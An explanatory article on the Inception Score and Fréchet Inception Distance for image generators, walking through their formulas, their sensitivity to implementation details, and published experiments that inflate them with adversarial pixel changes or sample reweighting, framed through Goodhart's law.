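# How the Inception Score fails when it is optimized directly

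## What the Inception Score measures

Researchers use the Inception Score (IS) to rate image generators, models that turn random noise into pictures. They run the generated pictures through an image classifier, the Inception network, and combine its outputs into one number between 1 and 1,000. The score is high when the classifier assigns each picture to one class with high probability and the pictures together cover many classes. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), and papers still report it, including *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026).

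The Inception Score is a proxy for the quality and variety of pictures, which people cannot measure directly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Anyone who optimizes a proxy hard enough will eventually raise it without improving what it stands for. This is easy to do when the proxy contains a neural network. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the network classifies it in a way a person would not, usually by following the network's gradients (the directions in which small changes to the pixels move the output most). Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, used such alterations to raise the score almost to its maximum with pictures that looked no better.

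### Why a GAN is hard to grade

Salimans and colleagues wanted a way to score generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's images from real ones. The generator's training loss is a poor score because it depends on the current strength of its discriminator, and each GAN has a different discriminator.

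Some other generative models assign a probability to every possible image. A standard test of these models is to compute how probable each makes a set of held-out real images (their likelihood) and prefer the model with the higher figure. A GAN only maps noise to images, so researchers can draw unlimited samples from it but have no formula for how probable it makes a given image. They can estimate a probability density from the samples, but *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which such estimates were often wrong. The same work found that a model can have high likelihood and produce bad images, or have low likelihood and produce good ones.

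The remaining option is to have people judge the images. Salimans and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort generated images from real ones. The results varied with the set-up of the task and the workers' motivation. They also changed drastically when workers received feedback on their mistakes, because the workers learned to spot flaws, which made the generators look worse. The team proposed the Inception Score as an automatic alternative.

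### The formula and its bounds

The Inception network learned to classify from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image x it outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class, which add up to 1. Call this list p(y|x), where y is the label. The average of these lists over all generated images is p(y), the overall share of each class. The score is

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) ] )

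Here E is the average over generated images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. For lists p and q, it is the sum over classes of p ln(p/q), which is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. The exponential only makes the values easier to compare.

Taking the logarithm of the score and writing ln(p/q) as ln p − ln q splits it in two:

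ln IS = E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) ] − E[ Σ p(y|x) ln p(y) ]

In the second term only p(y|x) changes from image to image, and its average is p(y), so the term becomes Σ p(y) ln p(y). Both terms are now entropies with the sign reversed. The entropy of a list, H = −Σ p ln p, is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes share it equally. So

ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x)

where H(y) is the entropy of the average list and H(y|x) is the average entropy of the individual lists. This difference is the mutual information between image and label: the amount by which seeing the image reduces one's uncertainty about the label the classifier will give it. The two things that Salimans and colleagues wanted are both in it. A picture of a clear object should give a list with low entropy, and a varied set of pictures should give an average list with high entropy.

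Entropy is never negative, so ln IS is at most H(y), and the entropy over 1,000 classes is at most ln 1,000. The score therefore cannot exceed 1,000, and it reaches 1,000 only if the classifier is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly across all the classes. A KL divergence is also never negative, so ln IS is at least 0 and the score is at least 1. With K classes, the range is 1 to K, as *Poolformer* (2025), a paper on modeling long sequences, also proves.

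The example below uses a classifier with four classes to make the arithmetic easy to follow. In the first three rows, the generator makes each class equally often, so H(y) is ln 4, or 1.386.

| What the classifier outputs | H(y) | Average entropy per image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for the image's own class, 0.1 for each other class | 1.386 | 0.940 | 1.56 |
| 0.97 for the image's own class, 0.01 for each other class | 1.386 | 0.168 | 3.38 |
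| 1 for the image's own class | 1.386 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.97 and 0.01, but the generator makes one class only | 0.168 | 0.168 | 1 |

The score more than doubles from the first row to the second because the classifier becomes more confident. Every image keeps its label, and the mix of classes stays the same. Clearer images would raise the classifier's confidence, but so would any other change to the pixels that it happens to respond to. The last row shows the failure that the score detects well. A generator that produces only one kind of image gets the minimum score, however sharp its images are.

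### Agreement with human ratings

The first evidence that the score tracks human judgment came from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Salimans and colleagues showed workers an even mix of real images and images from their best generator, and the workers classified 78.7% of them correctly. When the generated images were limited to the top 1% by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the high-scoring images were harder to tell from real ones. The researchers also removed their training techniques one at a time and scored the results. Real images scored 11.24 and the full method 8.09, while a version without the component that lets the discriminator compare images within a batch scored 3.87. The researchers thought the ranking matched how the images looked.

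This is decent evidence for a narrow claim. The drop of seven points is modest, since guessing would give 50% and the researchers could sort the images with over 95% accuracy. All the generators in the comparison had also been trained on some other objective. Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide" for models trained by an independent criterion and warned that "directly optimizing Inception score will lead to the generation of adversarial examples". They also noted that the score closely resembles the training objective of an earlier model, CatGAN, and reported less success when they trained with such an objective.

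Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017), in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets*, disputed even part of the narrow claim. On the usual reading, H(y) measures variety and the entropy of the individual lists measures quality. That reading predicts that H(y) will rise as a GAN trains, but it usually fell when they trained GANs on CIFAR-10. The other term varied widely even among real photographs, averaging 2.14 for trucks and 3.80 for birds, so a generator could gain by making more trucks. They concluded that the score mainly tracks diversity, with no reliable evidence that it tracks quality. They argue that it agrees with human raters because, in practice, generators with more varied output also tend to make better pictures. If so, the agreement depends on the generators of the time and could disappear with a different kind.

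### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not use real images. Barratt and Sharma show why this matters with a one-dimensional example. The real data are numbers from two classes, each following a bell curve, one centered on −1 and the other on 1. The best possible classifier's predictions are uncertain near zero and grow more certain farther out. A generator that puts half its output at minus infinity and half at plus infinity therefore gets the maximum score of 2. A generator that spreads its output evenly from −100 to 100 also scores well. Both score higher than the true distribution, which has many points near zero, where the predictions are uncertain.

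*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 232.2 for 50,000 real ImageNet validation images, which were kept out of the classifier's training. Every generator in the paper's main comparison scored higher, from 256.7 to 318.8. Yet in its study of human preferences, people still chose real images more often than those of the strongest generator tested. Above the score of real images, a higher score is therefore not evidence of greater realism. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports that a generator called MeanFlow scored 346 under strong guidance, a setting that pushes each image toward its class. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, a later metric that, unlike the Inception Score, compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, was a poor 25. Another version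 of the model, run without guidance, scored 205 but had a distance of 7.7.

The score also does not measure variety within a class. Lucic and colleagues point out that a generator can get a perfect score by making a single picture of each class and repeating those 1,000 pictures. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) state in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* that the score does not penalize lack of variety in generators that receive the class label as an input. For these generators, the label already guarantees an even spread over classes. The score also ignores the true mix of classes. If the real data contain ten times as many dogs as boats, a generator that makes equal numbers of each still does better on H(y) than one that matches the data.

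A generator that stores its training images and outputs them scores as well as those images do. Lucic and colleagues call this a "memory GAN" and note that the Fréchet distance also fails to detect it. Barratt and Sharma therefore want anyone who reports an Inception Score to add separate evidence that the generator is not copying.

### How the number depends on the computation

All of this assumes that everyone computes the same number, and they often do not. Two training runs of the same classifier end with different weights, because training involves chance, and the score is sensitive to the difference even when accuracy is not. Barratt and Sharma scored the same real images with three versions of the Inception network:

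| Network | CIFAR-10 training images | ImageNet validation images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 11.24 | 63.0 | 75.6% |
| Inception v3, Torch | 9.74 | 63.7 | 77.2% |
| Inception v3, Keras | 10.85 | 65.9 | 77.7% |

The two v3 networks are almost equally accurate, but the Keras network gives scores that are 3.5% higher on ImageNet and 11.5% higher on CIFAR-10. Published methods often differed by less than that. For example, Zhou and colleagues reported a record of 8.91 on CIFAR-10, less than 4% above earlier results of 8.87 and 8.59. Barratt and Sharma also found that the most widely used code ran a version of the network with 1,008 outputs instead of 1,000. The documentation for MMagic's Inception Score tool still includes a warning that using a different copy of the network may change the results significantly.

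The score also depends on how many groups the images are split into. The original method divides 50,000 images into ten groups of 5,000, scores each group against its own average list, and reports the mean. With 1,000 classes, each average is estimated from about five images per class. Smaller groups give lower scores because each image pulls the average further toward itself, and a group of one image would always score 1. Barratt and Sharma found only a small effect on CIFAR-10 images, which scored 9.91 with a single group and 9.81 with twenty. *Object-Centric Image Generation from Layouts* (2020) reports that papers in one subfield used three to five groups, too few images and, in one case, a different classifier. Barratt and Sharma propose computing the average list once over the whole set and dropping the exponential, so that the grouping no longer affects the mean.

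A further problem is that many of these scores come from generators that never trained on ImageNet, while the classifier can only assign ImageNet labels. CIFAR-10 photographs show things like cats, ships and trucks, but Barratt and Sharma found "milk can", "threshing machine" and "fox squirrel" among the classifier's ten most frequent labels for them. They also measured the average entropy of the classifier's output, this time in bits. It was 1.97 for ImageNet validation images, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 images and 6.51 for random pixels, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among about 4, 25 and 91 classes respectively. In bits, CIFAR-10 images are closer to random pixels than to ImageNet images. Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for ImageNet generators.

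Even on ImageNet, scores from different pipelines are not comparable. Real validation images score about 64 in Barratt and Sharma's table and 232 in that of Yang and colleagues, so a generator with a score of 150 would look more than twice as good as real photographs on the first scale and clearly worse on the second. The lower figure is hard to square with the 1.97 bits just mentioned, which would imply a score of about 255 if the labels were evenly spread. A likely cause is the order of the images. The validation set has 50 photographs per class, so a program that reads it class by class puts only 100 classes into each group of 5,000, which keeps each group's score well below that of the full set. That would also explain why the groups' scores varied so much, with a standard deviation of about 8 on ImageNet against 0.15 on CIFAR-10.

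## Driving the Inception Score to its maximum

Salimans and colleagues warned in 2016 that optimizing the Inception Score directly would produce adversarial examples, but they did not demonstrate it. Barratt and Sharma demonstrated it in a January 2018 note. The Inception network is differentiable, so anyone with a copy can compute its gradients. Barratt and Sharma used these gradients to build a procedure that outputs one image after another, as a generator does, and achieves a score close to 1,000.

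### The procedure

The procedure meets the two conditions for a perfect score, H(y|x) = 0 (certainty about every image) and H(y) = ln 1,000 (an even spread over the classes), as follows:

1. Take a starting image x, such as random pixels or the output of an existing GAN.
2. Choose a target class j.
3. Compute the gradient of p(y=j|x), the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. For every color value in the image, its sign shows whether a small increase would raise or lower that probability.
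4. Move every color value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability: x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓ p(y=j|x)).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to N times, then output the image.
6. Take a new starting image and the next class, going back to the first class after the thousandth.

Steps 3 to 5 push the target's probability toward 1 and the others toward 0, so the entropy of that image's list approaches zero. Step 6 adds variety by using a counter to cycle the target through all 1,000 classes. If every list has a 1 at its target, the average list over a full cycle has exactly 1/1,000 for each class, and its entropy is ln 1,000. The procedure raises one probability at a time and never computes the Inception Score.

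Barratt and Sharma point out that copying the training data is a special case of this procedure. If the starting images are training images and N or ε is zero, the procedure outputs them unchanged.

### The scores

In the first run, the procedure started from uniformly random pixels, with ε = 0.001 and N = 100, and produced images that scored 986.10 but still looked like noise. Without the alterations, such images could score at most about 11 (1,000/91), because the classifier has 1,000 classes and its average uncertainty about random pixels equals that of an even choice among 91 of them.

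The second run started with images from a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) trained on CIFAR-10. A WGAN is a variant in which the second network estimates a distance between real and generated images. The altered images scored 900.15 (900.10 in the note's appendix), but Barratt and Sharma judged that they looked no more natural than before. Real CIFAR-10 photographs score about 11 at most, and the best generators of the time scored around 10.

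The logarithm of the Inception Score can be at most ln 1,000, or 6.908 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). The log score was 0.014 nats below this maximum for the noise images and 0.105 nats below it for the WGAN images. If the shortfall was the same for every image in a run, the classifier gave the target class a probability of at least 99.8% for the noise images and about 98% for the WGAN images.

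The second run is more telling because it defeats both halves of the score at once. A score of 900 means that the classifier sorted the WGAN's images almost evenly into 1,000 classes, but CIFAR-10 has only ten, so nearly all the variety the classifier registered was absent from the images. The score also wrongly ranks the noise above the WGAN's images.

Neither run changed a generator's weights. The WGAN was trained in the ordinary way, and Barratt and Sharma altered its images afterward. *Score-Guided Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) incorrectly describes 900.15 as the score of a GAN trained to maximize the metric. These runs don't show whether a generator can learn to make such images by itself.

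### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had introduced the update in step 4 three years earlier as the fast gradient sign method, a fast way to make a classifier err. The method takes a correctly classified image and changes it by one step of size ε that increases the classifier's loss on the true label. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, the first version of the Inception network, gave a photograph.

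Their explanation for why such small changes work starts from a unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average size of m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. Each input moves by only ε, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and an image at the Inception network's usual input size has about 268,000 of them (299 × 299 pixels with three color values each). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small shifts to add up in the same way, and the success of a single straight step is good evidence for that.

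Barratt and Sharma call their procedure identical to this method, but it is closer to a later version. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) repeated the step many times and aimed it at a chosen class, using Inception v3. Their update follows the sign of the gradient of ln p, while Barratt and Sharma's follows the sign of the gradient of p. The signs are the same because the gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, which is positive. Unlike Barratt and Sharma, Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the network considered least likely and limited the total change to each pixel.

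Kurakin and colleagues found that changing an image in one large step amounts to adding heavy noise, which at the largest step sizes made images unrecognizable even to people. Many small steps fooled the network more often and left the picture intact. The researchers judged changes of up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels to be slight noise, if visible at all. One hundred steps of 0.001 can change a color value by at most 0.1, which is about 13 levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1 and about 25 if they run from 0 to 1. Unsurprisingly, then, the WGAN images looked much the same afterward.

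The noise result also had precedents. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by randomly mutating them and keeping those that an ImageNet classifier labeled most confidently. They kept the best image for each of the 1,000 classes, which is the kind of collection that the Inception Score rewards. Images that started as static reached 99% confidence for 45 classes, but the median across all classes was only about 22% after 20,000 generations. Barratt and Sharma attacked a different network, so the comparison is loose, but following gradients clearly takes much less work than random mutation.

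Goodfellow and colleagues had already applied gradient steps to noise on a smaller scale. Their CIFAR-10 classifier gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of random images. It classified about half of these as frogs and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks, so H(y) would be too low for a high score. Moving images toward chosen classes solves this problem. One gradient step toward a target class succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the success rate to fall with more classes, since a step toward one class may also raise the probability of another. With 1,000 classes and up to 100 steps per image, Barratt and Sharma still came within 1.4% of the maximum score.

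### Failure with a perfect classifier

All this suggests a repair: compute the score with a classifier that nobody can fool. Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, described earlier, shows why that would not be enough. The two bell curves in it are N(−1, 2) and N(1, 2), and the classes are equally common. Reading the 2 as the variance, the log-odds that a number x belongs to the right-hand class are

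((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / (2 · 2) = x

so the best possible classifier gives that class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Take a generator that outputs only −1 and 1, half the time each. At x = 1 the classifier gives the right-hand class a probability of 0.731, and the entropy of (0.731, 0.269) is 0.582. By symmetry the same holds at −1. H(y) is ln 2, or 0.693, so the score is exp(0.693 − 0.582), or 1.12. Now move the two points out to −10 and 10. The classifier's probability rises to 0.99995, the entropy almost vanishes, and the score is 1.999 out of a possible 2. The same calculation for other generators gives:

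| What the generator outputs | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.12 |
| The true distribution | 1.22 |
| Numbers spread evenly from −100 to 100 | 1.97 |
| −10 and 10 | 1.999 |

A generator that outputs only 10 and −10 scores well above one that reproduces the data exactly, even though a draw from the real data would be that far from zero only about once in ten billion times.

Adversarial examples are not involved here, because the classifier makes no avoidable mistakes. Its probabilities are exactly right for any x that came from one of the two classes. But they only measure how likely each class is relative to the other, so they can't show that x is very unlikely under both. The Inception network has the same limitation, since its 1,000 probabilities must add up to 1 whether the input is a photograph of a dog or static. A more robust classifier would make the score harder to exploit with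 invisible changes to the pixels, but exaggerated examples of each class would still score higher than typical ones.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law applies

Barratt and Sharma never mention Goodhart's law, a name used for several different effects. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as what happens when the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses under optimization. They describe a system with many possible states, each with a value for the goal G and the proxy M. Someone who cannot observe G keeps only the states where M exceeds some threshold. For the Inception Score, a state is a set of images, M is the set's score, and G is how good and varied the images look to people. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between G and M can fail.

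In the regressional variant, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. A state with a high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has positive noise, so G will usually be lower than M suggests. If the goal and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of a top scorer's lead comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is mild, because picking the highest M is still better than picking at random.

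That is a fair description of light use of the Inception Score. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of their images by score, people found them somewhat harder to tell from real photographs, so selecting by score helped somewhat. When two methods' scores differ by less than the scores from two copies of the classifier, part of the difference between the methods may well be noise.

The extremal variant fits the attack much better than the regressional one. Regressional effects shrink the improvement that comes with a higher score, but here the score rose by some 890 points with no improvement that Barratt and Sharma could see. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into states unlike those in which people observed the relationship between score and quality. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation.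 The evidence that the Inception Score tracks quality came from ordinary GAN output with scores below 12, and neither sharpened noise nor a WGAN picture adjusted for 100 steps resembles that output.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal variant into two kinds, "model insufficiency" and "change in regime". The attack is a case of model insufficiency, in which the proxy rests on a relationship learned from limited observations that is roughly right near those observations and wrong elsewhere. The Inception network was trained on photographs, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such networks behave reasonably only in a thin region around their training data. The one-dimensional example is a change in regime, in which the proxy and the goal are related differently in different regions, so even a relationship learned correctly in one region may not hold in another. As a generator's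 two points move outward from zero, they fit the data better until about ±1.4, where the average squared distance from a data point to the nearer of the two is smallest. Beyond that, the fit gets steadily worse while the score keeps rising.

The extremal reading seems better than the causal one, although there is a case for both. In the causal variant, an intervention raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Altering pixels to get the desired classifier outputs looks similar. But changing the grades stops them from measuring learning, while the attack leaves the classifier and the formula untouched. The altered images would score 900 even if someone had found them by luck among a huge number of random images, and gradient ascent is a fast way of searching for them.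 Still, searching for an image and changing one are hard to tell apart.

The fourth variant, adversarial, requires a second agent with its own goals who exploits the first agent's reliance on the proxy. Using adversarial examples is not enough. Barratt and Sharma had no such opponent, because they chose the metric, ran the optimization and judged the results themselves, and the gradient they used is not an agent with goals. The label would apply if a conference rewarded high scores and a researcher submitted altered images to win. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

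The images would be the same in both cases, so the adversarial category fits awkwardly with the others. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a blog post about the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions are statistical. Its author came to mind the second point less. Manheim and Garrabrant allow that an adversary may work by creating extremal effects. For the Inception Score, this means that strong optimization is enough to expose the weakness, even if nobody wants to exploit it.

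How bad the failure is depends on the comparison. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. It proves that the outcome depends on how often large gaps between measure and goal occur. Each run was merely useless compared with its own starting images, since the noise remained noise and the WGAN pictures looked no better. Choosing between the runs by score would be harmful, because the noise scored higher than the WGAN pictures.

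### What the attack proves

An obvious objection is that nobody submits noise to a benchmark. Researchers trained published generators on other objectives and computed the Inception Score afterward. Readers would also immediately notice that something was wrong with a CIFAR-10 score of 900, because real photographs score 11.

The attack refutes the general claim that a high Inception Score implies good images, because one counterexample is enough to do that. The later *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* also reports very high scores for images of low perceptual quality. The attack is not evidence that anyone faked a published score, or that the better-scoring GANs of 2018 made worse images.

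Optimizing the score directly need not produce an implausible result. Someone could stop the procedure after a few steps instead of 100, or alter only some of the images, and report a believable improvement of half a point. A reader who saw only the score could not tell this from real progress, and would also need some assurance that the classifier had not guided the generation of the images. That assurance is fairly good for a GAN trained without the Inception network, but it weakens as the classifier's output enters the training. Barratt and Sharma argued that even selecting models by their scores gradually has a similar effect.

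Barratt published code for computing the Inception Score in November 2017, two months before the note appeared. The code's README, which the open-source software catalog Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Inception Score Pytorch*, recommends against using the score to evaluate generative models. By January 2024, other GitHub users had made 122 copies of the code.

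## How the Fréchet Inception Distance can be fooled

The Inception Score does not compare generated images with real ones. About half a year before Barratt and Sharma published their attack, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) fixed this by introducing the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones. FID can still improve when the images do not, even without retraining the generator.

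### Comparing generated with real images

FID uses the Inception network but stops just before the class probabilities, at a layer that represents each image by 2,048 numbers, its features. Heusel and colleagues computed the features of all the training images and of 50,000 generated ones, then took the mean and covariance of each set. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for real images, and m and C those for generated images, the distance is

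FID = ‖μ − m‖² + Tr( Σ + C − 2(ΣC)^½ )

The first term is the squared distance between the two average feature lists. The second compares the covariances, which measure how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, whose standard deviation is σ for real images and s for generated ones, the second term is σ² + s² − 2σs, or (σ − s)². A distance of zero means both the means and the covariances match.

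A complete comparison of the two distributions would cover all their properties. Heusel and colleagues compared only the first two moments, the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons", and assumed the features follow a multidimensional bell curve, or Gaussian. The formula gives the squared Fréchet distance between two such Gaussians.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) corrects the failure in the one-dimensional example, where a generator that outputs only −10 and 10 gets almost the maximum Inception Score. The real data there have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.73. With the number itself as the only feature, the generator's FID is (10 − 1.73)², or about 68, while the true distribution gets 0. A generator that repeats one picture per class also does worse on FID, because its images don't vary within a class.

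Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging celebrity photographs in six ways, including blur, noise and black rectangles. FID rose steadily as the damage increased. The Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved, though faces are a hard test for it because ImageNet has no class for them.

### Matching only the mean and covariance

Suppose the real data follow a standard normal distribution, and a generator outputs −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance between them is 0, although the generator produces only two values.

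In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) proves that for any data with finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance. If the data are not Gaussian, a Gaussian can match them. If they are, independent variables that take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability can be stretched, rotated and shifted to match. Chen also built artificial Inception features that formed two clusters but had the mean and covariance of real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 items in each set, the Fréchet distance between artificial and real features was 2.00, compared with 1.99 between two sets of real features.

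Those lists of numbers did not come from images. To make actual images, Chen started from 512 images of noise and used gradient descent on the pixels to bring the mean and covariance of their features close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs held out from the reference set. When the experiment was repeated with CIFAR-10, the noise images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

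All these numbers are high because the samples are small. The covariance of 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate from 512 images. The features of 512 images vary in at most 511 of the 2,048 directions, and a different sample varies in somewhat different directions. Two sets of real photographs therefore appear to have different covariances, which adds to the distance. With Chen's CIFAR-10 features, the distance between two real sets fell from 24.3 with 2,000 items each to 1.99 with 25,000. The noise images had to reproduce the directions in which one small sample happened to vary, and gradient descent only partly succeeded.

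The comparison also favors the noise, because Chen fitted it to the same reference sample that was used to score it, including that sample's chance features. The held-out photographs had no such advantage, so 24.7 against 58.6 is weaker evidence than it looks, although someone cheating on a benchmark with a fixed reference set would have the same advantage. The clustered features demonstrate the formula's blind spot more clearly. The noise images also depended on a second weakness, the network's ability to give noise the features of a photograph.

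### Fooling the network

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues studied this second weakness in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022). They tried to make noise score well and good photographs score badly on both metrics.

To lower the FID of noise, they paired each noise image with a real photograph and took 100 gradient steps to bring its features close to the photograph's. For the Inception Score, they used much the same method as Barratt and Sharma, but with random target classes. To spoil photographs, they either pushed the features away from their original values or lowered the classifier's confidence, and they capped the change to each color value.

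| Images | IS, CIFAR-10 | FID, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.54 | 0 | 250.74 | 0 |
| Photographs changed by at most 0.005 | 2.62 | 142.45 | 3.08 | 3,013.33 |
| Photographs changed by at most 0.01 | 2.50 | 473.19 | 2.88 | 7,929.01 |
| Optimized noise | 94.87 | 9.94 | 136.82 | 1.05 |

Each attack targeted one metric, so the two metrics' columns describe different altered images. If color values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels. People cannot see this change, but it moved ImageNet photographs to a distance of 7,929 from the originals. The noise reached a distance of 1.05, far better than the 7.7 of the MeanFlow generator mentioned earlier. The Inception Score results for noise were less extreme. Noise scored about half as high as real photographs on ImageNet but eight times as high on CIFAR-10.

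This noise has a low FID because each noise image has nearly the same features as one photograph. The two sets of features therefore nearly match in every respect, including those that the mean and covariance leave out, so the formula has little to do with the low score. The noise should also score well under any other comparison of the same features, which means that a fix has to change the network that computes them.

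Alfarra and colleagues did this with adversarial training. At each training step, they searched for a small change to the image that increased the classifier's loss, then trained the classifier on the changed image. They called the distance computed with the resulting network R-FID. In its more robust version, photographs changed by at most 0.01 were at a distance of 4.5 from the originals instead of 7,929. Noise optimized against the new network reached a distance no lower than 340. When the Inception Score was computed with such a network, CIFAR-10-sized noise scored 1.01, almost the minimum.

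But R-FID has a different scale from FID. Faces from StyleGAN2, one of the best GANs of the time, had an FID of 2.65 but an R-FID of 113.8, while the R-FID between two halves of the real face dataset was only 0.006. The noise, with an R-FID of 340, was therefore about three times as far from ImageNet as good generated faces were from real ones, though this comparison is loose because the datasets differ. Alfarra and colleagues took the 113.8 as evidence that R-FID better distinguishes generated images from real ones. It could equally mean that R-FID responds to differences people don't care about.

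### Matching ImageNet classes

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues lowered FID without changing any pixels. The network turns its features into class scores in one linear step, so they suspected that the features mostly encode ImageNet classes. ImageNet has no class for people, and when they measured which parts of generated faces influenced FID most, these were usually regions outside the face where the network had found a "seat belt" or a "bow tie".

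They then generated 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and gave each one a weight. They used gradient descent to adjust these weights to minimize the FID of the weighted set, keeping the images and the generator fixed. They then sampled 50,000 faces with replacement, using the weights as probabilities. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78, which would normally be considered a breakthrough.

To find out whether the faces had improved, they recomputed the distance with features from other networks. The optimization did not use these held-out feature spaces, so recomputing the distance in them tests whether a gain is real.

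| Network that supplies the features | Random faces | Chosen faces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV, which learned without class labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP, which learned to match images with captions | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

The gain is smaller for networks whose training has less to do with ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 is a poor check even though the optimization never used it, because it learned the same task as the Inception network. The CLIP result may reflect a small real improvement, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues could not see a clear one. Good faces and faces with visible flaws were about equally common among those with the highest and the lowest weights. On four other datasets, the same method cut FID by 42% to 72% and the CLIP distance by 5% to 11%.

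A similar mismatch can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network trained to classify ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar variety, and found that Projected FastGAN had more distorted faces and a much worse CLIP distance. They concluded that knowledge of ImageNet classes had leaked from the discriminator into the generator. In a related case reported in *BRICS* (2023), Projected GAN had the lowest FID and the highest Inception Score of the methods compared but the worst CLIP-based distance. Agreement between FID and the Inception Score is therefore weak confirmation, since both depend on the same Inception network.

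Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still defend FID for everyday use. They write that large values reliably indicate failed training, that the metric is dependable for following a training run, and that gains from tuning a model's settings usually correspond to better images. Their evidence for the last claim is conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, not a controlled test. FID is less reliable for comparing models that differ substantially in architecture or training, because one may reproduce ImageNet classes better for reasons unrelated to quality. In such cases they recommend confirming any gain with a network not trained on ImageNet.

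### Errors without any gaming

FID can also mislead when nobody is trying to lower it. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that an FID computed from N generated images is too high on average by about K/N, where K depends on the generator. Using the same N for every generator does not fix this, because K still differs. They trained two GANs with identical architectures, and which one had the better FID depended on N. They propose computing FID at several sample sizes, plotting the results against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0, which estimates the FID for an unlimited sample. The Inception Score is also biased for finite samples, but it is too low on average.

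FID also depends on how images are resized and compressed. The Inception network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so most images must be resized. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that common FID programs shrink images without blurring them enough first, which leaves jagged artifacts that change the features. Their Clean-FID program standardizes the resizing. JPEG compression also changes the features. If the training images were JPEG files, compressing the generated images can improve FID even though compression discards detail.

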